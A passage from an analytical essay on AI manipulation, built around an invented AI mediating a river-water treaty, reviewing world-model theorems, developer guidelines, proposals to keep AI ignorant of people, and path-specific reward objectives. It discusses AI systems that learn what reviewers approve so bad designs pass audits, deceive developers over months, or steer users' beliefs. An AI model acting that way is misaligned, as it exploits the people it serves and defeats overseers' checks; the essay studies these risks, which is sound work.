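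A more serious weakness is that a system can have the necessary information without a concept of manipulation, or even a prediction about anyone's mind. The mediator might follow a rule never to mention the nine days to people who lived in the lower town that summer. If those are the people who panic, the rule could be right 95 percent of the time. The system following it would carry the required 0.49 bits without representing what they were about.

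Such a rule fails when the correlation behind it no longer holds. Ten years later, the residents may have calmed down while newcomers have picked up exaggerated stories about the shortage. In another valley, people might fear floods rather than drought. Reliable avoidance has to work in new situations like these, and three mathematical results seem to show that a system can't achieve that with correlations alone.

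### What the theorems on world models add

The oldest of these results comes from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator observes the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by its entropy (zero if the outcome is always the same). They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. They call this regulator a "model" of the system only in the sense that its actions are a function of the system's states.

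Suppose a photograph informs calm councillors but panics frightened ones, while a chart informs frightened councillors but bores calm ones. A mediator that shows the photograph to the calm and the chart to the frightened informs everybody. The outcome never varies, and the mediator's choice depends on each councillor's state, so the mediator is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. But if a third message would panic everybody, a mediator that always sent it would also produce a constant outcome. It would count as an equally good regulator, yet it would need no information about the councillors. The theorem therefore can't show that avoiding manipulation requires a model in any interesting sense, although people sometimes cite its title as if it could.

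Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a result closer to the one required for the argument in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment whose variables affect one another, and let the environment change in many ways, for example by fixing one of the variables at a new value. If the agent still makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of these changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its decisions. If its decisions are always optimal, the reconstruction is exact. A rule based on who lived where would fail under such changes. The agent must in effect have learned that memories of the shortage cause panic and that living in the town matters only because it causes the memories.

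Their main theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the other variables that affect how well it does. This assumption holds for diagnosing a disease but not for treating it, because only treatment changes the disease. A mediator's messages are meant to change what the councillors believe and feel, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the mediator. It applies better to a separate filter that judges whether each draft would manipulate, since the verdict doesn't change the draft or the listener. If the filter stays accurate as towns, listeners and reservoirs change in enough ways, it must have learned roughly what makes messages manipulative. Its definition of manipulation would still come from whoever decided which verdicts count as correct.

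In 2025, Richens, David Abel and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that do change their environment. If such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, each taking several steps, it must have learned a predictive model of that environment, and one can extract the model from its choices. Suppose a message has a 20 percent chance of frightening the negotiator. For each *k*, one asks the agent to choose between two goals over 100 attempts, frightening her at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A perfect agent would pick "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 19 and "at most *k*" from 20 upwards. This switch shows that the agent acts as if the probability is about 20 percent. Longer sequences of attempts and better agents give more precise estimates.

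This comes closer to showing that a capable mediator must predict how its messages affect people, but several of its assumptions don't fit a negotiation. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and can always return to earlier states. A mediator can't see the negotiator's thoughts, and the negotiator will remember the first 99 attempts. The theorem also requires competence at a wide range of goals, which in this example includes frightening the negotiator on demand. This comes close to assuming that honest competence requires manipulative competence, so the theorem is little help in deciding whether a mediator could be good only at honest goals and have no such model.

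Richens, Abel and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that look only one step ahead. To choose the next message, such an agent only has to know that the chart will do better than the photograph, not by how much, so one can't recover the probabilities from its choices. A mediator trained to make each reply as good as possible on its own might therefore avoid manipulative replies without a full model of the negotiator. It would still need some information about which replies manipulate, as the table above shows. And it could miss manipulation that builds up slowly, for example if 20 replies each make her slightly more anxious and none looks objectionable by itself.

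None of the three theorems is about manipulation, and each would apply just as well to a system that exploits people. If the negotiator's fear is part of the environment, a system that meets the conditions of the theorem about general agents can predict her fear, but the mathematics does not distinguish manipulative ways of causing it from other ways. The theorems therefore give some support to the claim that a widely competent mediator needs a model of humans, but no direct support to the claim that it needs a concept of manipulation. The second claim needs a further premise, that the system must sort messages by whether they manipulate in situations where no simpler feature would work instead. This premise is plausible, but it is a claim about manipulation that the theorems do not prove.

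### Whether the information comes from the model that persuasion uses

If the mediator does need to know whether the remark about the nine days would inform this councillor or panic her, it has to predict how she will react. A manipulator could use the same prediction to decide whether to make the remark. This overlap is the main reason for thinking that honest advisers and manipulators share a skill, and it explains why developers can't easily remove one ability and keep the other. Some researchers would rather build AI that doesn't model people at all.

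Some of this information doesn't have to come from a model of the councillor, though. Whether the danger is real depends on the reservoir, and the mediator can ask her how likely she thinks another shortage is. If she says 90 percent and the forecast is 5 percent, the mediator learns that her fear is out of proportion without having predicted anything about her. The mediator can therefore work with a smaller model of her, but this doesn't separate the two abilities, because her answer would be just as useful to a manipulator.

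The overlap is also uneven. The results of Moore and colleagues and of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that a system can be a strong persuader while knowing little about the person it is talking to. It would need to know more to tell whether a remark suits her situation or exploits an old fear.

The premise is too strong if it means that persuading people and avoiding manipulating them use exactly the same model. A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that whatever lets a system reliably tell which messages would manipulate a particular listener would also help it, or someone who controlled it, to manipulate her. The reverse doesn't follow. Hippias could lie about sums because he could do them, but a system that floods people with claims may be able to manipulate them without knowing when it is doing so.

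The weaker version is enough to support the conclusion that a reliable avoider refrains because of its disposition. It also implies that a persuasive system that knows little about its listeners may already be competent enough to manipulate some of them but not competent enough to avoid doing so. If so, developers could not make the system safe by limiting its understanding of people, although this might make its manipulation less precise.

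Researchers could test how far the two abilities overlap by taking a model that predicts listeners well, gradually impairing that ability, and measuring both how persuasive the model is and how often it manipulates people when told not to. If the argument is right, avoidance should get worse as the predictions do. If avoidance got worse but persuasion didn't, that would support the uneven version of the premise. If neither got worse, that would be evidence against the argument.

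### How developers word the rule

AI developers already ask their models to avoid manipulation, and their wording presupposes that the models understand much about manipulation. The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its model Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

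"Accurate and relevant" is close to Noggle's standard. To apply it to the riverbed photograph, Claude would have to know how likely another drought is and how frightened the negotiator already is. To avoid exploiting a weakness, it has to recognise that she has one, or at least that a message would work mainly because of it. The rule of thumb about disclosure is closer to Susser and colleagues' account and mostly requires self-knowledge, because Claude has to know why it chose a message before it can ask whether it would be comfortable saying so. On its own, the rule would miss the manipulation by Janice's father, who might readily admit that he was trying to make her feel guilty.

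Anthropic leaves this judgement to Claude instead of giving it a complete definition of manipulation. It expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default when reasoning, because human text plays such a large role in its training. In effect, the company is relying on Claude to have already learned the ordinary concept of manipulation, including the borderline cases that people dispute.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, relies more on explicit rules. The October 2025 version commits OpenAI to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 version leaves these "red lines" unchanged. They mainly concern what people may do with the models. A company can enforce part of such a commitment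 by closing the accounts of people who run influence campaigns, which does not require the AI itself to have a model of manipulation.

The new version goes further on the model's own conduct. OpenAI organised it around five values, including human agency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. The model may raise these, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

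This passage requires a detailed human model and then restricts how the system uses it. To follow it, the mediator would have to predict that the negotiator would reject the treaty if she noticed the clause about August, and then point the clause out to her. A manipulator that made the same prediction would bury the clause in an appendix. OpenAI gives a similar reason for the whole revision in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

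Both documents show that the companies expect their models to use judgement about the listener, and have not tried to write rules that would make this judgement unnecessary. They are not evidence that the models behave as the companies expect. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI made a similar admission about its models in the 2025 version of the *Model Spec*.

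How well a model learns that judgement may depend on which cases its developers choose to explain. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the *Model Spec* have answers that several principles would support, so they teach little about difficult cases. An example in which the mediator forges the flow data would have this fault, because almost any rule about honesty forbids forgery. The true remark about the nine days would be more instructive, particularly if the example presented it twice, once to a councillor who had underestimated the danger and once to one who already thought of little else.

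## Avoiding manipulation by not modelling people

Anthropic and OpenAI rely on their models to judge how a message will affect its reader. Some AI safety researchers would rather build systems that know too little about people to make this judgement. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the case for this approach. Ramana Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from very capable AI. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can.

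They use "human model" broadly, to include even a program that only predicts whether people will approve of a plan. They don't claim their arguments are decisive, but they wanted more researchers to work on practical designs without human models, which they thought the field was neglecting.

### Checking the work of a system that knows little about people

Suppose a city wants an AGI to design its transit system. The developers test it on data for an invented city, then on stranger data, and each time the design looks sensible and comes with good supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the developers should trust the design more if the system doesn't model people. A system that knows only about transit can make a design look good mainly by making it good. If it also knows what people find convincing, it can use that knowledge to make a bad design look good, and the developers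 have only their own judgement to detect this.

As an invented example, suppose half of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the system has no information about the reviewers, perhaps 10 percent of its bad designs pass by luck, and an approved design has a 90 percent chance of being good. If the system has learned what reviewers like, and 80 percent of its bad designs pass, that chance falls to 53 percent. The city then learns almost nothing from the review, since half the designs were good to begin with.

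Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit, and compare it to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies the same comparison to regulation. An independent testing body could use detailed human models to simulate how people would respond to an AI system, but if the models became public, companies could tune their systems to pass the simulation.

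Even if the system is ignorant of people, the audit isn't fully independent, because developers who reject a design, adjust the system and try again are also selecting for designs that get past them. In the example with the ignorant system, the city has a 5 percent chance of building a bad design if it gives up after one rejection, and a 10 percent chance if it keeps trying until a design passes. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but they think this selection pressure is much weaker than in a system that searches for what reviewers will approve every time it produces a design.

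The audit argument works best when the quality of a result doesn't depend on whether people approve of it. A bus route's speed, for example, is the same whatever anyone thinks of the route. The argument works less well for an AI mediating a river dispute, because a treaty fails if either council refuses to sign it, however well it divides the water. The mediator therefore has to consider what the councils would approve.

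### How close modelling is to manipulating

Kumar and Garrabrant also claim that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". They mean that a small change, such as a programming mistake, could turn a system that models people well into one that manipulates them. They expect mistakes in general to do more harm when the system has information about what people value, because its errors can then depend on that information.

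OpenAI once made a mistake of this kind while training its early language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of both the reward and a penalty meant to keep the text natural. Together, the reversals trained the model to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else, and the researchers noticed only when training had finished. The same bug in a reward for solving abstract puzzles would presumably just have produced a system that was bad at puzzles.

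One commenter on the 2019 post thought the claim about closeness was magical thinking. If a police data scientist fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict which crimes detectives will solve, nobody would tell her to stop because her formula is too close to a system that tries to commit the perfect crime. This is a fair objection to the claim as Kumar and Garrabrant worded it. The regression can't choose crimes, though a criminal could use its predictions to pick the one detectives are least likely to solve. The objection is weaker when applied to a mediator, which already chooses its messages partly by predicting how people will respond.

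Garrabrant later gave a different account of closeness in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He still thought that a system modelling people might start manipulating them, but he was now mainly concerned with what an overseer could detect. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to look inside a very capable system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope that they could distinguish a system modelling people for legitimate reasons from one trying to manipulate them.

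Suppose an overseer can read the river mediator's internal predictions and finds one that the photograph of the dry riverbed will make the negotiator panic. An honest mediator would make that prediction so it can leave the photograph out, while a manipulative one would make it to choose when to show the photograph. The overseer can't tell from the prediction alone which kind of mediator it is. In a system that designs turbines, any such prediction would be a warning sign. Garrabrant's proposal is therefore easier for overseers to enforce, since it forbids modelling people as well as manipulating them.

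This argument is better than the original one, and the crime regression doesn't undermine it. Its strength depends on how pessimistic one is about oversight. Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, but he was much more hopeful that overseers could learn to spot it.

### Designs that restrict what a system thinks about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Garrabrant's institute, had already described a system with this kind of restriction, which is explained in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's minds. The AI could understand materials and machines in any detail, but it could represent minds only with simple models from an approved list. For the river, the list might include "farmers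 irrigate when the soil is dry" but nothing about fear or pride.

To enforce the list, the system or its monitors would have to notice every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people affect. This is hard because even the river's flow in August depends on when the orchard owners open their sluices, which depends on what they expect their neighbours to do. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it. In Arbital's example, an AI opens a new subject involving people once a second. At a minute per check, 60 people would have to work around the clock to review the 86,400 subjects it opened each day.

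In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the idea was worth much attention yet. He thought it would be shocking if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, it has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble in another way.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a similar design called "STEM AI". Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to check that it models nothing else. A system that passes this inspection might still build another system that models forbidden subjects. STEM AI also couldn't help make later AI systems safe for people, since its own safety comes from not modelling people. It might even make matters worse by speeding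 up the technology needed to build those later systems.

### Shah's replies

Many plans for making AI safe use people's judgements to train it, and Garrabrant worried that this leads a system to model people whatever its purpose. Shah replied that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. People could train a system to answer physics questions without it learning much about people, but a system that sells things has to model customers however its developers train it.

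Garrabrant answered that in the plans he had in mind, people judge how the system reasons as well as its results. A result in physics can be right or wrong regardless of who checks it, but any standard of good reasoning may partly reflect how people happen to think. A system that learns to satisfy its overseers will therefore learn something about them. Shah accepted this point and said he had started with a stronger claim. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, a number he said he had made up, but give a marketing system only about 1 percent more.

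This concession also creates a problem for Garrabrant. If a system learns about people from having its reasoning overseen, then keeping it ignorant of them means giving up much of that oversight. The system would have to discover how to reason largely by trial and error, and might end up reasoning in ways that people find hard to follow. Suppose that ignorance and oversight would each prevent harm in 60 percent of accidents. Together they would prevent harm in 84 percent if they failed independently, but developers who had to give up one to get the other would prevent it in only 60 percent.

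Garrabrant wanted researchers to study both approaches because he wasn't satisfied with either. He said they carry different kinds of risk and that he wasn't sure which was worse. Shah thought that very few plausible routes to a good outcome avoid human models. Asked to compare whole plans, he guessed that the one with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. The plans they had in mind were ambitious because a system that knew nothing about people would have to produce technology powerful enough to make the world safe from other AI. Garrabrant gave this a small but not negligible chance. This disagreement doesn't need to be settled for less ambitious goals, such as building a safe tool for designing bridges.

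### Whether the ignorance would last

Tasks that don't seem to be about people can still contain information about them. As Kumar and Garrabrant admit, a transit system is for people to use, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever designed them. One commenter suggested that nearly every concept we use is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. Another replied that the aim is to avoid particular dangers, and that a definition under which only fundamental physics is safe must be wrong. The reply seems right, because knowing that passengers need seats doesn't help anyone deceive a transit authority.

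Telling the system what to do causes a more serious kind of leakage. Each bit of information about what someone wants can at best halve the number of possible plans, so picking one treaty out of a million takes about 20 bits. The councils could supply these by stating their terms, for example that the lower town needs a guaranteed flow in August. The system would then learn what they want but not what frightens them. But people often leave out conditions they consider obvious, and a system that can fill these in has learned more about them than they stated.

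A capable system might also rebuild the skill that its developers left out. Suppose they build an AI from separate modules and switch off the one for understanding people. To handle problems that nobody foresaw, such as repairing a machine that doesn't exist yet, the AI would still need some general ability to learn new subjects. It could use that ability to learn about people, and understanding them is useful for almost any goal. Shah thought a science-only system would be the less risky option if it were somewhat smarter than people, but he was much more afraid of one that was far smarter, because it might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about the people in it. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

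Developers could make relearning harder by controlling what the system sees. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Filtering human text is a weaker version of the same idea. But a mediator has to work outside a virtual world, and every session with the councils gives it new evidence about how people respond.

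### Manipulating people without knowing it

A system that doesn't model people could still manipulate them. Suppose a simple mediation program uses A/B testing to choose its opening message in hundreds of valleys. It records only which of two messages it used and whether the parties signed. They sign in 40 percent of sessions that open with a chart of the flow data and 55 percent of those that open with a photograph of a dry riverbed. After about 90 sessions with each message, the difference would be roughly twice its standard error, and a program that selects messages by signing rate would be showing the photograph nearly every time, with no data on whether it informs people or panics them.

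The program now arguably has a human model, though a very limited one. If so, developers who want no human model must also stop the system from learning from people's reactions. That would prevent this kind of drift, but the system could still frighten someone by chance and could not detect it.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, software that chooses what to show each user. If its developers reward it for keeping people watching, it could steer users into a long video series, because people are reluctant to abandon something they have already spent hours on. It can do this without the concept of a sunk cost, by learning that people who watch four episodes tend to watch a fifth. Language models can also pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating human text, where it is common. Whether such cases count as manipulation depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues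 cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Even if a program can't be reckless, its developers can be, for example by rewarding a result without ever checking how the program gets it.

Field experiments show that recommender systems can have lasting effects on people, but they do not show that these effects are manipulative. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of the social network X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. There were nearly 5,000 users, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right*. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological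 one did not have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people continuing to follow conservative activists they had started following because of the algorithmic feed. They detected no effect on which party people supported. An earlier study found no political effect from switching off the algorithm on Meta's platforms.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a platform's temporary content moderation campaign, meant to promote social good, had an effect the platform clearly didn't intend. The recommender learned from how users behaved during the campaign and changed what it showed them, which made the platform more engaging long after the campaign ended.

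Feed algorithms model people narrowly, typically by predicting what users will click on or reply to. This makes them poor evidence about systems with no human model, but better evidence about a system whose developers have removed most of its understanding of people and still reward it for what people do. Such a system can have large effects that it does not represent and so cannot avoid.

### Partial human models

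Perhaps a system could know enough about people to be useful but too little to manipulate them. A commenter on the 2021 conversation suggested an AI that understands people only as well as a five-year-old does, with no limit on its ability to perform physical tasks. She also suggested an AI that understands one culture well and cannot adapt to others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise lists narrow, specialised knowledge among the ways to make an AI safer. Even Yudkowsky's genie might have a somewhat better model of its programmers' intentions than of other minds, provided the model wasn't good enough to manipulate them.

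Kumar and Garrabrant are sceptical of compromises. They conclude that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it isn't. They also think developers should decide which early on. There is a good reason to agree when a system talks to people. A five-year-old knows that crying gets results but is a poor judge of when an adult's worry is out of proportion. An AI with the same understanding could put pressure on the lower town's negotiator but couldn't tell when it had gone too far. An AI that understood only one culture would have the same trouble with people from any other.

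An understanding of people may also be hard to remove from a system that uses language. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for the parts of 20 open language models that respond to other people's mental states. For example, they compared the models' activity on stories about someone with a false belief (Tom looks for keys that Mia has moved) and on stories about an outdated bus timetable. They then switched off the units whose activity differed most, never more than 1 percent of the total. The models got worse at questions about mental states and implied meaning, but showed no clear loss on tests of general language ability. An AI mediator with the same damage might miss that a negotiator who says "We've had promises before" is asking for a guarantee.

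The evidence is only suggestive. Switching off the same number of the least responsive units did about three quarters as much damage as switching off the units linked to mental states. Three of the eight methods for finding those units produced most of the result. It was also unclear whether the damage was greater for implied meaning than for language in general. More precise methods might separate the two abilities better.

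Limiting an AI to a partial model of people makes more sense as protection against long-term deception of its developers than against simpler manipulation. To deceive its developers for months, an AI would have to predict what they will check and believe, and a partial model might make such plans fail. Frightening a negotiator into signing requires much less prediction, since one well-timed photograph can be enough.

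### Which tasks the approach suits

Leaving out human models is most promising for tasks where people can state the goal in advance and check the result without relying on how convincing it looks. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers can compare its predictions with shapes measured in a laboratory. Much of physics and engineering is similar, and he favoured steering AI towards such work. Such a system can avoid manipulating people without any model of manipulation. This doesn't contradict the argument that reliable avoidance requires such a model, because that argument covers only advisers that have to consider the listener.

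The river mediator is such an adviser, and it can't do its job without a model of people. The towns could still use a system without one to forecast the river's flow and calculate how much water each proposed treaty would leave them, but they would need someone else who understood both councils to mediate.

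## Avoiding manipulation through indifferent aims or fixed rules

A mediator has to understand the two councils, but it might still be safe if it had nothing to gain from exploiting them, or if strict rules governed what it could say. Proposals of this kind let a system have a detailed model of humans but try to prevent manipulation without relying on a concept of it. Some change the system's aims, and others restrict its messages regardless of its aims.

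### Removing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows how a decision leads to a reward, with nodes for the decision, the reward and other relevant factors, and arrows from causes to effects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. Her decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so she has an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but she has no incentive to control it because her decision can't change it.

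Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an "instrumental control incentive". A system has this incentive for a variable, such as attendance, if being able to choose its effect on that variable separately from all its other effects would change its reward. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. A chain shows only that the incentive is possible, because the diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is.

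A mediator that earns its reward from signatures has two such chains, one through the negotiator's understanding and one through her fear. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem in a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system could gain by showing posts that stir up strong feelings. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing those opinions.

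This remedy doesn't suit a mediator. The negotiator, as modeled on arrival, would reject any treaty she would accept only after an explanation, and explaining treaties is the mediator's job. The developers need a reward that counts the effects the mediator's messages have through her understanding but not those they have through her fear.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to construct an indifferent aim. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. In the mediator's case, the designers would mark the negotiator's fear as delicate and choose a default action, such as reading out the agenda. They would estimate how afraid she would be after the default and score every other message as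 if her fear were at that level.

In symbols, let *F*(*a*) be her fear after message *a*, and let *U*(*a*, *F*) be the chance that she signs, given the message and her fear. Ordinary training looks for the message with the highest *U*(*a*, *F*(*a*)). A path-specific objective looks for the highest *U*(*a*, *F*(*a*₀)), where *a*₀ is the default. With some invented numbers, the two scores might look like this:

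| Message | Her understanding | Her fear | Chance that she signs | Chance if her fear stayed at the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda (the default) | Poor | Calm | 30% | 30% |
| Chart of the river's flow | Good | Calm | 50% | 50% |
| Photograph of the dry riverbed | Poor | Panicked | 70% | 30% |

A mediator with the ordinary reward shows the photograph, and one with the path-specific objective shows the chart. The second mediator may correctly predict that the photograph would panic her, but it gets no credit for a signature caused by panic, so it has no reason to use that prediction.

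Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score each action as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains the agent nothing, so it goes the long way. It still takes the short way if the person has fallen in for some other reason. The agent can respond to the delicate part of the world without an incentive to change it.

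They also tested the method on a simulated recommender system. Users grew more interested in whatever topics the system showed them, and the system gained by making their tastes more predictable. When the researchers treated these tastes as delicate, they drifted more slowly but didn't stop drifting, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' tastes somewhat.

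### What indifference leaves out

The drift continued because a system with no incentive to change something can still change it as a side effect. Suppose the mediator could also show a short film that explains the flow data better than the chart does but panics the negotiator as much as the photograph does. If her fear stayed at the default, the film would give a 55 percent chance of a signature, against 50 percent for the chart. The path-specific objective compares only these figures and ignores her actual panic, so it ranks the film higher, and would do so even if the film were only slightly clearer and far more frightening.

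Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions. The negotiator's fear seems less likely to be stable. Vivid explanations tend to be both clearer and more frightening, so a mediator that looks for clarity will tend to choose frightening explanations, and its effect on fear won't be random. Farquhar and colleagues recognise this kind of problem, and give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising.

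The method also lets a system exploit a weakness that it didn't cause. If the negotiator arrives in a panic, her fear counts as part of the situation, like the person who has already fallen into the river. The mediator can then choose whatever message works best on a panicked person. If the film frightened her on Monday, the mediator can exploit that fear on Tuesday. Susser and colleagues treat exploiting a vulnerability as central to manipulation, whoever created it.

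Whether the method prevents manipulation depends partly on whether manipulation has to be intentional. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves, for a formal definition of intention, that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. A mediator that is optimal for the path-specific objective therefore doesn't intend to frighten the negotiator when it shows her the film. If manipulation requires that intention, the mediator hasn't manipulated her, even if she signs a bad treaty because she is frightened.

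### Who draws the diagram

Someone has to decide which paths the reward should ignore. Ignoring all effects of fear would be a mistake, because fear is sometimes appropriate. If the forecasts have worsened and the negotiator isn't worried, a good mediator might need to worry her. On Noggle's account, only fear that doesn't suit the situation is a fault, so a designer who agreed with him would mark "fear out of proportion to the danger" as delicate. That label already contains a theory of manipulation. A designer thinking of Janice's father would also mark guilt.

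Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and that mental states are hard to observe. Carroll and colleagues point out that even the line between a person's beliefs and her preferences may be unclear, so two careful designers could draw different diagrams of the same conversation. The method therefore relies on the designers' own model of manipulation. If they forget about guilt, the mediator keeps its incentive to use it.

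The mediator still needs a very good model of human behavior. To score the photograph, it has to work out what the negotiator would do if she had seen it and stayed calm. Nobody can observe this directly when the photograph does panic her. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't settle such questions without further assumptions, except for effects over a single step, but that a simulation can. They also note that replacing the default value with the real one restores the ordinary objective. Anyone who can change *F*(*a*₀) back to *F*(*a*) in the mediator's training could therefore train a manipulator.

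Some evidence suggests that aims affect how today's language models behave, although it concerns instructions and tasks rather than path-specific training. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations, added goals such as steering the user towards a particular option or making the user more dependent. With these goals, DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted towards emotional control, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that incentives changed models' behaviour when they were part of the structure of a bargaining or committee task, but not when they were only stated in the prompt of an inbox-sorting task. Deleting a sentence about signatures from the mediator's instructions might therefore achieve little if the rest of its task still depended on getting them.

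### Caring whether the listener understands

One could go further and build a mediator that supplies relevant information without caring at all what the negotiator ends up thinking. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, says this approach has much in its favor but rejects it. He thinks the most important use of very capable AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them to people. He doubts that the kind of AI he studies, which would work somewhat like a human brain, could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood.

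Byrnes wants an AI to be like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and thinks hard about how to set them straight. A mediator who didn't care whether people understood might read the same flow table aloud three times to a councillor who had misread it the first time. Clearing up confusion means choosing words for their effect on someone's beliefs, and because beliefs are entangled with desires, the AI will also shape what people want.

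A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that an AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments without aiming for any particular conclusion. If someone fully understood an argument and still dismissed it because of a prior belief, the AI would not press further. The mediator would work hard to make the August clause clear, but would have no preference about whether the negotiator then signed or walked out.

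This is a good answer to the objection, and it would be fairly easy to turn into a reward. After each session, the developers could ask the negotiator what the treaty would give her town in a dry year, what the town would have to give up, and what the best argument against the treaty was. They would score her answers the same way whether or not she signed. Panic usually makes people worse at answering such questions, so the reward would discourage the mediator from causing it, and the mediator would need no separate concept of manipulation. The film, for example, would lose its advantage over the chart if it left her too frightened to follow the figures.

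The method can still go wrong. People who think a treaty is obviously good tend to assume that anyone who rejects it hasn't understood it. If they write or mark the questions, the reward for understanding becomes partly a reward for agreement. The method also does little for someone like Janice, who understands everything about her trip and her father's feelings and cancels out of guilt. Another commenter observed that religious believers and conspiracy theorists can also sincerely want others to understand, and can't tell that they are wrong. A mediator with a faulty forecast could likewise be very effective at passing its mistake on to others.

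Another suggestion in the discussion was to limit which effects on beliefs an AI may consider. It could try to make someone understand the question they had asked, while ignoring what they might do as a result. If it was worried about the outcome, it should explain why in a note rather than express the worry through its framing. For the mediator, this would mean writing "I think the August guarantee is too low for a dry year" at the end of its summary, where both councils could see it and disagree. The commenter accepted that such limits would sometimes make an AI less useful.

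### Rules about what to say

Instead of changing the mediator's aims, its developers could give it fixed rules about its messages. The towns could check whether it follows them without knowing its motives. The most obvious rule is to say only true things, but the mediator can obey that rule and still mislead people badly.

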